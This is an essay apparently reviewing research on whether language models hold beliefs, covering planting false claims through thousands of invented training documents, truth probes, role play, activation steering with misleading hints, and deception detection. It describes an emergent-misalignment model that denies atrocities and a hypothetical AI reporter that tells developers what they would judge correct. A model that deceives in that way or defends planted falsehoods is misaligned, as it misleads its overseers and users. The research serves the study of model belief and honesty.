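Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make the model Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims. Some were easy to accept, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

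1. They put the claim in a prompt, using the most effective of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible.
2. They edited the parts of the network associated with the fact.
3. They trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the claim all the time.

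One of the false claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. To see whether this claim affected the model's other answers, the researchers asked it for things like a program for a smart oven, or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. They also challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false and asking it to answer from first principles, having it look for errors in a text containing the claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns.

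The edited models did badly throughout. Prompted models did well until someone challenged the claim, and then they often abandoned it. Models trained on documents used most of the claims in distant contexts and defended them, sometimes trying to convert the other model. Asking models to reason critically for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) before answering made almost no difference. The exceptions were mostly absurd claims. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

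Direct questions aren't enough to test whether a model has a belief. In another experiment, a model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about the claim as well as a model trained on varied documents, but was much less likely to apply the claim elsewhere. Similarly, a person who has memorised a sentence for an exam may be able to repeat it but rarely apply it.

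The researchers also used an ordinary truth probe, which usually classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false, whether they had planted the claim by prompting or by training. So the probe gave much the same result for a claim that the model would defend and one that it would soon drop. In a stricter test, they planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, trained probes to tell the two apart, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. These probes identified most of the false claims. They missed only the most plausible, which were all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

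The model may still have believed the rest. The invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of that. People can also often tell that they learned something recently and still not doubt it.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a model believe new false claims without retraining it for each one. They trained a small model on documents about thousands of false facts, each with the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new false facts in that part of the prompt, and counted a response as showing belief only if it acted on the fact without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it. On simple questions, the share of responses showing belief rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.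 These beliefs still held up less well when challenged than beliefs trained in one at a time.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which raised its scores further. But as they acknowledge, training a model to do well on a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. The model may only have learned to act as if it believed what the prompt said. They therefore also checked the model's internal activity for words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words appeared when the original model dealt with a false fact from the prompt, but mostly did not appear in the trained models. This is some evidence that the training changed more than the models' outward behaviour.

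### Playing a part

The same kinds of test can help distinguish belief from role play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They used a truth probe to score false claims that the figure would have accepted, such as that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. On the scale they used, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

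Prompting alone made the model adopt Darwin's identity every time, but hardly changed how it represented truth. The researchers also tried two kinds of character training. For comparison, they included a model with "emergent misalignment", meaning that training on a narrow set of harmful examples had made it behave badly more generally. Its false claims included denials of historical atrocities. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

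| Further training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in further reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| More thorough character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful examples | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the first row, the model seems to be acting, since it talks like Darwin but drops most of his errors when challenged. In the second row, it defends the claims at least as often as the misaligned model does, but the probe shows less than half the shift. One explanation is that the model was still prompted to be Darwin during these tests, and a good actor stays in character when challenged. The comparison is rough because the misaligned model faced different claims. Still, the results show that a model can make a false claim, and even argue for it, without much change in a probe's measure of truth.

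### Belief-guided agency

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues asked whether belief-like states drive a model's choices. They gave models questions with a misleading hint. For example, a prompt might claim, citing the BBC, that New York is France's capital, and then ask what France's capital is. The model reasoned in writing and then gave a final answer.

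To measure how strongly the model represented each candidate answer, the researchers copied its activity at one point in the reasoning. They inserted the copy into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, that point counted as 1 for Paris, and otherwise as 0. The average over many points and layers is what they call the "belief dominance" of Paris. Subtracting the figure for New York gives a number that is positive when the right answer dominates. These are the medians for factual questions in two models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B:

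| What the prompt contained besides the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the wrong answer, such as "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The wrong answer, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The wrong answer, stated as a fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The wrong answer, from an encyclopaedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The wrong answer, and an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

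The models tended to give whichever answer was dominant. To test whether the dominance caused the choice, the researchers took activity that represented the answer the model hadn't chosen and added it at intervals as the model reasoned, stopping before the final answer. This shifted the balance between the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer they strengthened, compared with 50% expected by chance. A trial counted as a success if the relative probability of the answers moved the right way, even if the model's final answer stayed the same, so these figures don't measure how often the final answer changed.

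The experiment is good evidence that these states influence a model's output, but weaker evidence that they are beliefs. A model can represent New York without representing that New York is the capital of France. Merely mentioning that New York is a city lowered the score for Paris in both models, so the measure seems to respond partly to which topics are active in the model, regardless of what it believes about them.

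### Smokers and models

In the nicotine experiments, researchers independently varied what they told smokers about a cigarette and what it contained. They could change a smoker's beliefs only by talking to her. Researchers can also vary what they tell a model, but they can directly change the internal processing that turns those words into a response as well.

| Experiment | What researchers vary | What they hold fixed | What a difference in the results shows |
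|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers hear different things about a cigarette | The instruction | The amount of nicotine | Something that the instruction changed affects craving or betting. |
| Models receive different hints | The text of the prompt | The question and the model's weights | The text affects the internal state and the answer. |
| Models learn a false fact from documents | The training documents | The original model and the test questions | The training changed a whole pattern of answers. |
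| Researchers add activity to a model | The internal state | The weights and the text of the question | That state, or something added along with it, affects the answer. |

The last experiment comes closest to what Woodward's account of causation requires, because it changes the supposed belief without changing what anyone says. Placebo researchers have no comparable way to change people's beliefs about a drug. Other influences are also easier to rule out with a model, because it can answer the same question twice from the same starting point, whereas the smokers had to come back on another day in a different mood.

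But the added activity may also make the words "New York" easier to produce, so the model could become more likely to say them without taking anything new to be true. A useful control would be to add activity from a passage that mentions New York only to deny that it is the capital. The study also tested only two models, compared with about 24 people in each smoker study, so it provides little evidence about how other models work.

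None of these experiments on models has a real counterpart to the nicotine, but an experiment with a coding agent could. Researchers could tell the agent that a file is a spare copy or that it is the only copy, and separately vary which is true. If the agent deleted the file whenever they called it a spare, regardless of what it could have found by checking, they would know that what they told it mattered more than the facts. They could then look for the internal state responsible.

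### Beliefs that change with the prompt

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues describe models' belief states as "highly plastic". Some of this plasticity is what we would expect of a believer, because an encyclopaedia moved both models further than a Reddit post did, and people ought to trust encyclopaedias more. But even the Reddit post made the wrong answer dominant in Gemma, and a neutral mention of the wrong answer is no evidence for it.

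*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024) examined how 12 models represent their own beliefs and those of others, and found that these representations are clearly structured but easily disturbed by changes to the prompt. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring how far each belief can withstand a change of context, instead of asking whether a model's beliefs are stable. It also warns that a probe's probability is an estimate of how well the model's representations support a claim, not a direct reading of the model's credence.

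Suppose a model gives one answer in an ordinary conversation and the opposite answer after a long, misleading prompt. It may be lying the second time, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the prompt may have changed what it believes, in which case both answers are honest. To test a lie detector, researchers need examples that are definitely lies, and they can't identify those without knowing what the model believes.

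Context doesn't always change the underlying state. Telling a model to play Darwin changed what it said much more than how it represented truth. Perhaps models, like people, treat a claim from an encyclopaedia as information and a role as an instruction. People's beliefs also vary with context if Porot and Mandelbaum are right that we store them in fragments. But a belief that changed with every rewording wouldn't help much to predict what a model will do next.

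### The objection from behaviour

Many of these tests contribute to Chalmers's programme of propositional interpretability. To describe an AI system's propositional attitudes, researchers have to identify both the propositions it represents and its attitude to each. Friedman and Duede think current probes can't do this.

Their main example, taken from the philosopher Michael Bratman, is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. Accepting a claim means treating it as true for some practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. A cook who isn't sure whether a guest is allergic to nuts may plan the whole meal as if the guest were. An acceptance can be fairly coherent, apply to many subjects and guide action, so it could pass most of Herrmann and Levinstein's tests. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, while what people accept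 depends on what is at stake, so the same cook would not bet much money on the allergy.

Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start by studying how a model behaves in a wide range of situations, varying the prompt, the earlier conversation, the available tools and the model's training. They give an example from neuroscience, in which scientists studied fish that find their way by producing an electric field. The scientists first tested how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body, and realised that prey produce much narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they tested narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

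This is a strong objection to relying on probes alone. It is less of a problem for Slocum and colleagues, who tested behaviour in several settings and found that the behaviour sometimes didn't match the ordinary probe's results. But they mostly varied how hard someone argued with the model, not what would happen if the model was wrong.

Behavioural tests also have limits. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine developers who train an AI weather reporter by rewarding correct answers about things they can check, such as rainfall, and then ask it about something they can't check, such as sunshine. One possible system honestly reports its own best guess. Another gives whatever answer the developers would judge to be correct. If the developers make no mistakes during training, the two systems behave identically and earn the same rewards.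 Their answers differ only later, when the developers would get something wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system. The theorem is about training, but it also gives testers a reason to examine a model's internals, since two systems can behave alike in every test and still differ in whether they report what they believe.

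Evidence from a model's behaviour and from probes of its internal states is most useful in combination. Suppose a model says in a quiz that a certain mushroom is edible, but tells a user who is about to cook one to throw it away. If a well-tested probe gives the same result both times, the model is probably just being careful. If the probe's result changes along with the advice, without any new evidence about the mushroom, the model may not have a settled belief about it.
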